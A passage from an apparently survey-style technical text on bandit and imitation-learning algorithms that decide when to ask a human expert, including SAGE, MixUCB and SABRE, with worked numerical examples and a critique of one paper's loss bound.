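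The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's most likely and second most likely actions. Here it is $|f^*(x)|$, or 40 percentage points in the first two cases. It is also how much a wrong choice lowers the agent's chance of matching the expert. If the doctor favours B by 70 to 30, an agent that picks A matches 30% of the doctor's answers instead of 70%.

The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, called SAGE, starts with a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate models. In each round it does the following:

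1. It fits a model $f_t$ to the answers so far and picks the action that $f_t$ rates most likely.
2. It computes how far $f_t$ could be from the truth in this context:

$$\Delta_t(x_t)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}|f(x_t)-f_t(x_t)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\text{queried } s<t}\big(f(x_s)-f_s(x_s)\big)^2\le\Psi.$$

3. It queries the expert if $|f_t(x_t)|\le\Delta_t(x_t)$, and uses the answer to update the model.

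The constraint defines a looser version space than CAL's. It eliminates a candidate only when the candidate's predictions differ from the agent's past predictions by more than Ψ in total, whereas CAL eliminates a candidate after a single conflicting answer. Ψ is large enough that the true model stays in the version space with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose $f_t(x_t)=0.3$. If $\Delta_t=0.1$, the true value is between 0.2 and 0.4, so B is better under every plausible model and the agent doesn't ask. If $\Delta_t=0.35$, the true value could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.65, so A is better under some plausible models and the agent asks. The agent would not ask just because it was unsure whether doctors choose B 60% or 90% of the time, since B is the better choice either way.

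As long as the agent hasn't ruled out the true model, it chooses the expert's most likely action whenever it doesn't ask. All the regret therefore comes from rounds in which it asks, because it acts before seeing the answer.

### What the margin does to the bounds

Let $T_\varepsilon$ be the number of rounds with a margin of at most ε. Let *R* be the regret of the fitting method, meaning how much worse its predictions match the answers than those of the best candidate. *R* is about $\log N$ for *N* candidates and about $d\log T$ for linear models with *d* features. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove

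$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\lesssim\min_\varepsilon\Big\{\varepsilon T_\varepsilon+\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\},\qquad \text{queries}\lesssim\min_\varepsilon\Big\{T_\varepsilon+\frac{R\,E}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\},$$

where *E* is the eluder dimension, a measure of how little one answer reveals about other contexts.

A wrong choice in a close round adds at most ε to the regret, so close rounds add at most $\varepsilon T_\varepsilon$ in total. In any other round, a wrong choice means that $f_t$ and $f^*$ have opposite signs, so the distance between them is at least the margin, which exceeds ε. The round then adds at most the squared distance divided by ε. The squared distances sum to about *R* over the run, so these rounds add at most about $R/\varepsilon$.

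The agent may ask the expert in every round where the margin is at most ε. When the margin is larger, it asks only if $\Delta_t$ is still above about ε/3. It can make only about $RE/\varepsilon^2$ of these larger-margin queries before it has enough answers to estimate the model accurately.

The agent doesn't need to know the margins, because ε appears only in the analysis. With 1,000 candidates (*R* is about 6.9) and no margin below 0.2, the main terms are 35 for the regret and 173 times *E* for the queries, and both grow with *T* only through logarithmic factors. If the smallest margin is 0.1 instead, the regret term doubles and the query term quadruples. But the constants are large. For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the formula for Ψ gives more than 1,250 in the two-drug case, so the agent would need thousands of answers before it stopped asking about a patient type with a margin of 0.4.

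At the other extreme, every round may be close. The regret bound is then about $\sqrt{RT}$, and the query bound is *T*, which allows a query in every round.

### How far one answer carries

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of contexts in which every entry can still come as a surprise after all the earlier ones. Formally, it is the longest sequence $x_1,\dots,x_m$ such that for each *i* some candidate $f_i$ satisfies

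$$|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|>\beta\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\big)^2\le\beta^2$$

for a scale β at or above the one of interest. In words, $f_i$ is nearly right about all the earlier patients but clearly wrong about this one. With *N* candidates the dimension is at most *N* − 1. For linear models with *d* features it is about *d*, because answers about *d* sufficiently different patients nearly fix the whole model.

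The eluder dimension is infinite for a temperature cutoff. If the true cutoff is 38°C, an adversary can present readings of 39, 38.5, 38.25 and so on. Each time, a cutoff just above the newest reading would fit all the earlier answers but be wrong about the newest one. This is the same kind of attack as the binary search that defeats every learner in the help-desk model.

Random patients rarely have readings so close to the cutoff, and the disagreement coefficient takes this into account. The version in Sekhari and colleagues considers the candidates that are close to the truth on average, and measures how likely it is that at least one of them is still far off in a random context. For the temperature cutoff it is at most 2, as it was for CAL.

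When contexts come from a fixed distribution, a variant of SAGE has the same regret bound, and its query bound uses the disagreement coefficient in place of *E*. The variant keeps its query rule fixed for long stretches but updates its predictions after every answer. The disagreement coefficient is at most four times the eluder dimension.

Margins can also be spread evenly, a case between clear margins and none. For example, about 1% of patients might have a margin below 0.01 and 10% a margin below 0.1. Regret then grows like $T^{1/3}$ and the number of queries like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, that gives a regret of 100 and 10,000 queries, ignoring constants and the factors for *R* and the disagreement coefficient.

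Sekhari and colleagues show that, in general, no algorithm can avoid such a factor in the query count. They construct a set of $\sqrt T$ candidates for which any algorithm that makes fewer than $\sqrt T$ queries has a regret of at least $\sqrt T$ on some problem, even though the margins are large. For a million rounds, the set has 1,000 candidates, and an algorithm needs at least 1,000 queries to guarantee a regret below 1,000, although the logarithm of 1,000 is only about 7. Each candidate differs from the truth in only one context, so an answer about one context reveals nothing about the others.

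### When the expert only compares two actions

Sekhari and colleagues give an algorithm, AURORA, for an expert who only says which of two actions is better. It keeps a version space of preference models and lists the action that each model ranks highest. If the list contains only one action, the agent takes it without asking the expert. Otherwise, the agent picks two of the listed actions and asks the expert to compare them.

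At first the agent picks the pair at random from the list, to learn as much as it can. Once its estimated regret reaches about $\sqrt T$, it favours actions that already look good. If *g* is the smallest margin in any context, the regret is at most about $\min\{\sqrt T,\,E/g\}$ and the agent makes at most about $\min\{T,\,E^2/g^2\}$ queries, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. The authors conjecture that the query bound's dependence on *E* can be improved.

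These bounds describe how the number of queries grows, but they are too loose to predict the number itself. With two actions, a margin of 0.5, squared loss and δ = 0.01, the explicit query bound for a million rounds is more than $10^{16}$, while an agent that asked in every round would make only a million queries.

AURORA assumes transitive preferences, so a doctor who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) divides research on dueling bandits, the standard name for bandits that learn from comparisons, by whether it makes this assumption. Without it, there may be no action that beats all others, so researchers have to define the winner in some other way. AURORA's regret counts both compared actions, as if the agent had taken both. This is natural for a website that shows two adverts side by side, but not for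 a patient who can take only one drug.

An expert may give even less feedback, saying only whether the agent's choice was the one the expert would have made. To learn about drug B, the agent then has to prescribe it. Sekhari and colleagues show that regret in this setting is at most about $\sqrt{KTR}$, and can be much lower if margins are large and the eluder dimension is small. If each query may cover a second action that the agent does not take, the regret bound no longer depends on the eluder dimension. The agent can then act on its best guess and use the other action only to learn.

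### Why small margins force queries

The lower bound in the work on comparisons shows how many queries close calls can require. Sekhari and colleagues prove that if an algorithm guarantees regret of order $T^{1-b}$ on every problem, for some *b* up to 1/2, then on some problem it must make on the order of $T^{2b}$ queries. They first prove this for an ordinary bandit that can choose whether to see each reward, so the limit isn't specific to comparisons. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound gives the following values.

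| *b* | Guaranteed regret | Margin of the hard problem | Queries on that problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the agent has to ask almost every time. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, so *b* cannot be larger than 1/2.

In the second row, the doctor picks B 50.5% of the time and A 49.5%, or the other way round, and the agent has to find out which. Among *n* answers, the share for B typically varies by about $0.5/\sqrt n$ through chance. With 1,000 answers this is 1.6 percentage points, about three times the half point the agent is looking for. With 10,000 answers it is half a point, so the preference only begins to show. In general, a margin of *g* takes about $1/g^2$ answers to detect.

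An agent that stops asking much earlier is nearly guessing. In one of the two cases, it is likely to pick the wrong drug in about half the rounds, losing about 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 over the run. To guarantee a much smaller loss, it has to keep asking the expert. A margin of 0.0001 would be far harder to detect, but an agent that picked the wrong drug in every round would lose only 100. The worst margin is therefore just too small to detect with few queries but still large enough for the losses to add up.

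The table shows growth rates, not literal minimums. With two actions and *b* = 1/3, including the constants from the proof reduces the 10,000 queries to between one and two.

Multiplying the powers of *T* shows that regret squared times queries is of order $T^2$ on these problems, so halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many queries. Gangrade and colleagues found a milder trade-off, with mistakes times excess queries of order *T*. Their agent looks for rare errors by a rule that is otherwise always right. An error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 typically shows up within a few thousand queries, whereas detecting a preference with a margin of 1 in 1,000 takes about a million.

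### Permission to abstain

SAGE handles exact ties poorly. If $f^*(x)=0$, the estimate $f_t(x)$ is within $\Delta_t(x)$ of zero, which is the condition for a query. The agent therefore asks about this kind of patient every time, however many answers it has, even though either drug would do.

*Interactive Machine Learning*, Yinglun Zhu's dissertation, calls this behaviour noise-seeking and presents a remedy that Zhu and Robert Nowak published in 2022, before SAGE. In their setting, the learner answers a yes-or-no question about inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. Only the final classifier's error matters, so mistakes during learning don't count. The classifier may abstain for a loss of 1/2 − γ, which for small γ is slightly less than the expected loss from guessing at random.

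The learner computes a range that contains the true probability of "yes" for each input. With γ = 0.05, it acts as follows:

- If the range is 0.52 to 0.70, it answers yes without a query, because the whole range is above 1/2.
- If the range is 0.47 to 0.54, it abstains without a query, because the whole range is within 0.05 of 1/2.
- If the range is 0.42 to 0.61, it queries the expert.

The learner therefore queries only when a range is wider than γ, and it can stop once it has narrowed every range to that width. It needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ labels, multiplied by the disagreement coefficient, by a measure of the model class's size and by some logarithmic factors. Without abstention, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, where ε is the error allowed beyond that of the best classifier. For γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, $1/\gamma^2$ is 400 and $1/\varepsilon^2$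 is 1,000,000. When the number of candidates is finite, the number of labels a variant needs does not depend on ε.

This reduction in queries depends on Zhu and Nowak comparing their learner with the best classifier that cannot abstain. If that classifier could abstain too, the learner would have to find the exact edge of the band in which abstaining is best, and the number of queries would go back to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

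*Interactive Machine Learning* suggests that in medical imaging a human expert should take over the inputs on which the classifier abstains. These close cases then still take up the expert's time, even though they no longer count as queries for learning. The system could instead toss a coin, which seems reasonable when choosing between two drugs that are almost equally good. A coin toss adds γ times the share of abstentions to the error, or half a percentage point if γ = 0.05 and the classifier abstains on a tenth of the inputs.

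### Imitation over several steps

In imitation learning, an agent copies an expert in an MDP, so its mistakes also affect which states it faces next. The simplest method trains on recordings of the expert. Small errors then take the agent to states that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the agent acts and the expert labels every state the agent visits. This works well but takes much of the expert's time. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, the later ThriftyDAgger queries the expert only at states that are novel or risky. It treats a state as novel when several trained policies disagree, and as risky when the estimated chance of completing the task is low.

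Disagreement between policies can lead to unnecessary queries, as *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. If a robot can pass a table on the left or on the right, policies that learned from both kinds of example will disagree however much data they have. SAGE has much the same problem with tied drugs.

Sekhari and colleagues extend SAGE to episodes of *H* steps in an algorithm called RAVIOLI, which uses one model for each step. They prove bounds on both regret and queries that allow for a noisy expert. They also construct a problem with a noisy expert in which any method that learns only from recordings of the expert needs on the order of $2^H$ of them, or about a million for 20 steps. Noise compounds over an episode, so an expert who is right 75% of the time at each step gets through 20 steps without a mistake only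 about once in 300 attempts.

Applying SAGE directly would require the expert to have clear preferences in every state the agent might reach by mistake. RAVIOLI's bounds count cases where the expert's preference is unclear only in states that the expert's preferred actions would lead to. Human drivers, for example, are confident on the roads they normally drive but perhaps not in an emergency they have never faced. However, the bounds are weaker, because regret grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. As in SAGE, the expert answers only after the agent acts, so RAVIOLI cannot prevent a first mistake.

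An agent that learns from comparisons can outperform its expert. In the imitation version of AURORA, the expert compares two actions by how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. A chess player may habitually choose a weak move and still recognise the better one when shown both. Sekhari and colleagues prove that the regret relative to the expert falls by the total gain from such better actions, so it can be negative. DAgger has no such guarantee, because it copies what the expert does.

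### Several experts at once

Experts may be good in different states, as when one driver knows motorways, another city streets and a third rough tracks. In the version of RAVIOLI for *M* experts, every query goes to all of them, and a rule fixed in advance combines their answers. The rule may be a majority vote, or a vote only among experts with a clear preference in that state. Regret is measured against the combined policy, which can be much better than any single expert. The regret and query bounds are each a sum of one term per expert, and each query requires *M* answers.

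Sekhari and colleagues tested this on Cart Pole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent scores 1 point per step, up to 500. They trained a perfect policy and split the cart's positions into one, two, three or five zones, with one expert for each. An expert followed the perfect policy in its own zone and acted at random elsewhere, so when there were two or more experts, none could do the task alone.

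With one expert, the agent learned more slowly than DAgger but made far fewer queries. It did better in all four settings than a version that queried the noisy experts at every step, when both made the same number of queries. MAMBA, an earlier method that also learns from rewards, picks the expert it expects to do best from each state. It failed to learn the task with two or more experts because no single expert could finish an episode.

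The tested algorithm differs slightly from the one in the theorems because finding the largest possible error $\Delta_t$ is intractable for most models beyond linear ones. The experiments instead used an approximation, obtained by repeatedly retraining a network with four hidden neurons. A penalty weight also had to be tuned by hand. A weight of 1 mostly performed poorly, and the final values were 50 for up to three experts and 200 for five.

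## A contextual bandit that learns from experts and outcomes (MixUCB)

A feeding robot that tries to pick up a slice of banana sees at once whether the slice stays on the fork. SAGE would ignore that outcome because it learns only from the expert's answers. MixUCB, an algorithm by Su and colleagues, learns from both outcomes and answers. When the agent acts alone, it sees the reward for its action, and when it asks, it sees which action the expert chose.

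### The width rule

MixUCB builds on LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that never asks an expert. LinUCB keeps a range of plausible rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest upper limit. The agent then either earns a high reward or gets a poor outcome that lowers the action's range, so that it soon moves on to another action. This optimism helps the agent learn quickly, but at a clinic it means trying poorly understood drugs on real patients.

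MixUCB adds one check. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the highest and lowest reward that each action could have under any model that still fits the data.
2. It selects the action $a_t$ with the highest optimistic estimate.
3. It computes the width of that action's range,

$$w_t=\max_{f\in\mathcal E_t} f(x_t,a_t)-\min_{f\in\mathcal E_t} f(x_t,a_t),$$

where $\mathcal E_t$ is the set of plausible models.

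4. If $w_t$ is at least a threshold *D*, it asks the expert and takes the expert's action. Otherwise it takes its own.

Suppose *D* = 0.2. For one patient, drug A's reward is between 0.55 and 0.70 and drug B's is between 0.30 and 0.65. The agent selects A and prescribes it without asking, because A's interval is only 0.15 wide. For a second patient, A's reward is between 0.60 and 0.90 and B's is between 0.10 and 0.20. A's interval is now 0.30 wide, so the agent asks, even though A is better under every plausible model. SAGE would not ask about the second patient, but it would keep asking forever about two equally good drugs. MixUCB can stop asking once the interval for its chosen drug is narrower than *D*.

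### Learning from rewards and from choices

The set $\mathcal E_t$ is the overlap of two sets, one based on rewards and one on the expert's choices. Much like SAGE's version space, each set contains the models whose squared distance from a fitted model $\hat f$, summed over the data so far, is at most a limit β.

The agent fits $\hat f$ to observed rewards by least squares for the first set and to the expert's choices by logistic regression for the second. The data used for each set depend on what the expert provides.

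| Event | Reward data | Choice data |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | Reward of its action | None |
| The expert gives an action only | None | The action |
| The expert gives an action and its outcome | Reward of the expert's action | The action |
| The expert estimates all rewards | One estimate per action | Not used |

In the Boltzmann model, the expert's competence α and the rewards together determine how often the expert picks each action, so an agent that knows α can infer differences in reward from the expert's choices. If a doctor with α = 5 picks A over B 88% of the time, A's expected reward must be higher than B's by $\ln(0.88/0.12)/5$, or about 0.4. The agent has to know α because a doctor with α = 10 and a reward difference of 0.2 would pick A just as often.

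The two kinds of data complement each other. If outcomes show that A's reward is between 0.6 and 0.7, and choices show that it exceeds B's by 0.3 to 0.5, then B's reward is between 0.1 and 0.4, even if the agent has never tried B.

The expert's choices alone reveal the differences between rewards but not their level, a limitation that Su and colleagues do not discuss. Adding 0.3 to the reward of every drug does not change the doctor's probability of choosing each one. Suppose the agent has learned from thousands of choices that drug A's reward is exactly 0.1 higher than drug B's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, A's reward could still be anything from 0.1 to 1, a width of 0.9. With *D* = 0.75 and action-only feedback, an agent that tracked its uncertainty accurately would never stop asking the expert.

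Su and colleagues take the choice-based set from Sekhari and colleagues, whose proof requires that different scores always produce different choice probabilities. Boltzmann choices depend only on the differences between scores, so they violate this condition unless something else fixes the scores' overall level, such as one drug with a known reward. The query bound below therefore seems sound when the agent sees outcomes, but it needs an extra assumption when the feedback is only the expert's action. This looks easy to repair by having the agent ask only when some plausible model scores another action at least *D* above the agent's own. That rule depends only on differences, and it would limit the loss from acting without asking just as the original rule does.

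### The guarantee for actions taken alone

If the true model is in $\mathcal E_t$, then whenever the agent acts alone, its action is worse than the best one by at most *D*. The best action's true reward is at most its optimistic estimate, which is at most the selected action's optimistic estimate. The selected action's true reward is at least its pessimistic estimate. The loss is therefore at most the width, which is below *D* whenever the agent acts alone.

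Su and colleagues call this safety, so "safe" here means near-optimal expected reward. If the reward is 1 when a patient survives and 0 otherwise, a drug that raises the death rate by five percentage points lowers the expected reward by 0.05. With *D* = 0.1, the agent may prescribe it without asking. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) instead calls an algorithm safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline, such as a company's current strategy. *Safety by Design*, a workshop paper on constrained bandits, gives each action a cost as well as a reward, which is closer to a safety constraint.

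The guarantee also leaves out the rounds in which the agent asks the expert. In those rounds, MixUCB takes whatever action the expert picks, even if the action is bad according to its own data. With α = 1 and two drugs whose rewards differ by 0.9, the doctor picks the worse one 29% of the time.

### How many queries the rule makes

For a linear reward model with *d* features, Su and colleagues prove that the query count *Q* satisfies

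$$Q\le\frac{10\,\beta\,d}{D^2},$$

where β is the larger of the two sets' final limits and at least 1. Since β grows like $d\log T$, the bound is of order $d^2\log T/D^2$. Halving *D* quadruples it.

If the width is at least *D*, then the optimistic or the pessimistic estimate is at least *D*/2 away from the truth. The eluder dimension, which is about *d* for a linear model, limits how often this can happen. This argument depends on the agent learning from each answer. If it discarded the expert's choice, the width might never shrink.

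The bound is very loose for short runs. In a simulation with *d* = 6, *D* = 0.75 and 300 rounds, taking β to be exactly $d\log T$ gives a bound of about 3,650 queries. The actual count was around 100 or lower.

### What changes when the threshold is tuned

A clinic may set *D* from the largest loss it can accept for one patient. If it cares about total reward instead, Su and colleagues recommend a threshold that depends on how good the expert is. Let *c* be the expert's average loss per answer. The agent loses at most *D* in each round in which it acts and *c* on average in each round in which it asks, so up to constants and logarithms

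$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\lesssim DT+\frac{c\,d^2}{D^2}.$$

A smaller *D* reduces the first term and increases the second. The two balance at

$$D\approx\Big(\frac{d^2c}{T}\Big)^{1/3},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \mathrm{Reg}(T)\lesssim(c\,d^2T^2)^{1/3}.$$

With *d* = 10, *c* = 0.05 and a million rounds, *D* is about 0.017.

The query count depends only weakly on *T* when *D* is fixed, as Su and colleagues say, but the tuned *D* shrinks as *T* grows. Substituting the tuned *D* into the query bound gives $(dT/c)^{2/3}$ up to logarithms, so the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$, which is still sublinear. When a run lengthens from 10,000 rounds to a million, the bound for a fixed *D* rises by half, while the bound for the tuned *D* rises by a factor of about 32, including the logarithm.

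The agent also asks a better expert more questions. Cutting *c* to an eighth halves the tuned *D* and quadruples the query bound. If the doctor is perfect and charges nothing, the best policy is to ask about every patient. Su and colleagues point out that a fee or a user's annoyance can be added to *c*, which keeps the threshold above zero.

For an expert of fixed quality, the tuned threshold asks too often over a long run, as another bound in the same paper shows. An agent that acts alone keeps learning from its own outcomes, so its loss per round shrinks as its estimates improve instead of staying near *D*. Over *T* rounds these losses add up to about $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on *d*. With a fixed *D*, the expert's errors add only about $c\,d^2\log T/D^2$. Total regret then grows like $\sqrt T$ and the number of queries grows logarithmically, both slower than the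 $T^{2/3}$ rates of the tuned threshold. This does not contradict the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues, under which regret of order $\sqrt T$ can require a query in almost every round, because their agent sees an outcome only when it asks for one.

### How much a fallible expert loses

These formulas need a value for *c*. Su and colleagues derive one from the Boltzmann model. For *K* actions and a maximum reward *R*, they state that

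$$c(\alpha)\le\frac{R(K-1)}{e^{\alpha R}+K-1}.$$

A simple example contradicts this lemma. If two drugs have expected rewards of 1 and 0.9, a doctor with α = 10 picks the worse drug with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%, and loses 0.1 each time. The expected loss is about 0.027, nearly 600 times the stated bound of $1/(e^{10}+1)$, or about 0.000045.

The appendix adds no assumption, such as a minimum gap between rewards, that would make the lemma true. Its proof covers every list of rewards whose largest entry is *R*, including 1 and 0.9. The proof goes wrong by taking the worst case to be one action with reward *R* and all others with reward 0. A competent doctor almost never errs in that case. Cases with much closer rewards are worse, because the doctor errs often and each error still loses some reward.

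For two actions with a gap *g*, the exact loss is $g/(1+e^{\alpha g})$. Its maximum is about 0.28/α, at a gap of about 1.28/α.

| Gap between the two drugs (α = 10) | Chance of the worse drug | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 0.027 |
| 0.128 | 21.8% | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.00005 |

So under the lemma, the last row is the worst. With two actions, that ranking is correct only if α*R* is at most about 1.28, which means the expert is very unreliable.

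Research on reinforcement learning, which uses the Boltzmann formula as a soft version of "take the maximum", has correct bounds on the same quantity. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that the loss is at most $\log K/\alpha$, which is 0.069 for the two drugs. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2018) has a term for gaps above 1 that shrinks exponentially in α, much like the formula of Su and colleagues. For gaps up to 1 it adds a second term, $(K-1)/(\alpha+2)$, which is 0.083 here.

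The regret formula survives, because it takes *c* as given. What changes is how good an expert has to be.

### When asking beats pure trial and error

LinUCB has regret of order $d\sqrt T$. Comparing this with $(c\,d^2T^2)^{1/3}$, Su and colleagues conclude that MixUCB with the tuned threshold does at least as well if

$$c\lesssim\frac{d}{\sqrt T}.$$

With *d* = 10 and constants ignored, the expert can lose up to 0.1 per answer and still help in a run of 10,000 rounds, but only 0.01 in a run of a million. Asking helps most when the agent has a lot to learn and few rounds to learn it in. In a long run, the agent eventually learns more by trial and error than an imperfect doctor knows.

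The faulty lemma makes this condition look much easier to meet. Under the lemma, a doctor with α = 4.6 would be enough for a million rounds and two drugs. Such a doctor actually loses about 0.06 per answer at the least favourable gap, six times the limit, and α would have to be about 28 to meet the limit there. A smaller α could be enough for a doctor whose patients mostly present clear choices.

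Cao, Gao and Keyvanshokooh (2024), in *HR-Bandit*, reach a similar condition with an agent that may overrule its expert. Their agent can also advise patients to change something about themselves, such as their blood sugar, before treatment. It asks under the same width rule as MixUCB, but then takes the expert's proposal only if two things hold:

- The proposal's optimistic estimate is above the pessimistic estimate of the agent's own action, so the proposal could plausibly be better.
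- The agent is uncertain enough about the proposal, relative to its own action, for the outcome to be informative.

If the expert's proposals never fall short of the best action by more than η, regret is of order $\min\{\eta T,\,d\sqrt{KT}\}$ under some further conditions. The expert helps when η is below about $d\sqrt{K/T}$, which again shrinks as the run gets longer. A small η is harder to achieve than a low average loss, since a doctor who makes one terrible choice in a thousand has a small *c* and a large η. But even if the expert's proposals are adversarial, regret stays of order $d\sqrt{KT}$, the same as for the agent on its own. MixUCB has no such protection, and each query to a poor expert adds that expert's loss to the total.

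In simulations by Cao and colleagues, the expert gave the best advice 90% of the time and random advice otherwise. The agent that could ask the expert had lower regret than the versions that could not. When they lowered that rate to 30%, regret still grew sublinearly.

Asking an expert can also limit individual losses, as well as reduce total regret. LinUCB may incur large losses on its first few patients, and a good average over the year does not help them. A clinic might accept somewhat higher total regret if each loss the agent causes by acting alone is at most *D*.

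### Experiments with simulated experts

Su and colleagues ran MixUCB for about 300 rounds on one synthetic problem and three real datasets. In all four, a program acted as the expert.

| Data | Context | Actions | *D* | Expert's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2 random numbers | 3 | 0.75 | Noisy, α = 1 |
| Robot feeding | 5 numbers from a food photo | 6 ways to angle the fork | 0.5 | Noisy |
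| Heart disease | 6 numbers from a patient's record | 2 diagnoses | 0.625 | Always right |
| MedNIST | 6 numbers from a medical image | 6 image types | 0.625 | Always right |

On the synthetic data, the version with action-only feedback stopped asking the expert after about 100 rounds. The versions with outcomes or full reward estimates stopped in under 30. After that, all three earned about as much per round as the best linear model chosen in hindsight. None of them had LinUCB's early period of very low or negative rewards.

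The versions that received noisy choices earned less total reward than LinUCB, and only the version with full reward estimates earned more. When two actions differ by one point of reward, an expert with α = 1 picks the better one only 73% of the time. The agent learned well from these choices, but it also had to carry them out, which lost it more reward than LinUCB lost by experimenting.

The early stop with action-only feedback doesn't resolve the concern about reward levels, because the experiments replaced the two sets with a single region that has a convenient formula. This region shrinks after every expert choice as if the choice had measured a reward, so the agent stops querying the expert even if it hasn't learned the level. Su and colleagues also set the size of the region by hand instead of using the values from the theory.

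### Why richer feedback did worse on real data

On the three real datasets, the order reversed. The versions that learned from choices did better than the version that received a reward for every action, even though a full set of rewards contains more information.

Su and colleagues attribute this to the linear model. An agent learning from rewards has to predict their values, and real rewards are not linear in the features, whereas an agent learning from choices only has to score the right action highest. On MedNIST, the best linear predictor of rewards obtained about 10% as much reward as the best linear classifier.

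A small example shows how a linear model can rank actions correctly and still fail as a predictor. Suppose a measurement *x* is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the right diagnosis is "low" in the bottom third, "middle" in the middle third and "high" in the top third. A correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The best straight-line predictions of the three rewards are roughly

$$\tfrac13-\tfrac23x,\qquad \tfrac13,\qquad \tfrac13+\tfrac23x.$$

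The line for "middle" is never above both of the others, so an agent that relies on these predictions has no reason to choose it, however much data it collects. Yet the linear scores −3*x*, 1 and 3*x* give the right diagnosis the highest score for every *x*. Logistic regression on the expert's choices can find scores like these.

Part of the advantage comes from the scoring, because total reward includes the expert's actions and subtracts nothing for queries. In the two medical datasets the expert was always right, so every query earned full reward, and the action-only version asked most often. On the heart disease data it beat the best linear classifier in hindsight. That result is weak evidence of how well the agent learned, and a clinic that pays its doctors would also count the cost of the queries. The medical tests also don't show how the method performs when the expert makes mistakes.

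### A price that depends on the person

*To Ask or Not To Ask* tests a related rule on people. A feeding robot compares the optimistic estimate of its second-best action with the pessimistic estimate of its best one. It asks if the first exceeds the second by more than a multiple of the workload it predicts for the user, so recent questions can raise the threshold for the next one. Unlike MixUCB, the robot does not ask when one action is clearly best and only its exact success rate is unknown.

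In a study with 19 people, the robot had to pick up banana, carrot and cantaloupe. It usually asked about the banana and handled the other two alone. Its success rate was 26% higher than LinUCB's, and the users' workload rose 47% less than with a robot that always asked. The only participant with limited mobility, who often asks others for help in daily life, reported a low workload with every version.

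The workload model strongly affects how often the robot asks questions. People with limited mobility, together with therapists who simulated it, rated questions as slightly more work than other people did, averaging 0.40 against 0.36. In simulation, a robot using a model trained on data from the first group asked questions about 33% of foods, compared with 87% using a model trained on data from the second. With the first group's model, the robot's combined score for success and workload was 0.34, no better than always asking (0.36) or never asking (0.35).

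## A learner that asks whether actions are safe (SABRE)

SABRE is an algorithm that learns a strict safety constraint from an expert's yes/no answers about whether actions are safe. Bennett and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner as their running example. A feeding robot that drops a slice of banana can pick up another, but a vacuum cleaner that rolls down a staircase may never work again. Its owner might therefore want it to avoid every forbidden action, even while it is still learning.

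The robot's task is to clean as much floor as it can in a fixed time. It must not fall down the stairs, run over electrical cords or vacuum up the owner's possessions, but nobody has written these rules in terms of what its sensors measure. The robot has to learn them from the owner's rulings between cleaning sessions.

The robot may also ask about actions it did not take in the states it has visited, and SABRE depends on this. If the robot could ask only about actions it had taken, and it took only actions it knew to be safe, the owner would answer "safe" every time and the robot would learn nothing.

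### What a yes or no leaves open

Suppose moving forward is safe down to a certain distance from the stairs, and the expert gives a safety score that increases linearly with distance and is zero at that limit. If the score is 60 at 100 cm and 20 at 60 cm, the limit is 40 cm, so two scores are enough to tell whether moving forward is safe at any distance. If the expert had only answered "safe" at both distances, the learner would know only that the limit is at most 60 cm.

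Bennett and colleagues illustrate the same point by comparing noisy scores with noise-free rulings. An agent given the scores is unsure only in a narrow band around the limit, while an agent given the rulings is unsure about the whole gap between the nearest safe example and the nearest unsafe one.

The case for rulings is that people find them easier to give. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) also cites evidence that people are less consistent when they have to give numbers. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a filter trained on numeric costs did no better than the same filter trained on yes/no labels for the same 200 recorded runs. But safe and unsafe states were easy to tell apart in those tasks, and the filter only had to select from existing recordings. SABRE has to decide about states at the edge of what it has seen, where extrapolation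 matters more.

### Exploring where the rules disagree

SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and a fallback policy, such as standing still. Call a state disputed if the rules still in the version space disagree about at least one action in it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It forms the set of policies that every rule in the version space calls safe. The fallback policy always belongs to this set.
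2. It ignores the cleaning reward and gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step in a disputed state. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy in the set that earns the most of this reward.
3. The robot runs that policy for *m* episodes.
4. The expert rules on the disputed actions in the states it visited, and SABRE discards the rules that conflict with the answers.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several times with the same set of policies. Then it goes back to step 1, where the smaller version space usually allows more policies.
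6. After *H* such rounds, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, it optimises the cleaning reward over the policies it now knows to be safe.

As with CAL, if the expert never errs and the true rule is among the candidates, whatever the remaining rules agree on is correct, so every policy in the set is safe. Under these assumptions safety is certain, while near-optimal reward is guaranteed only with high probability.

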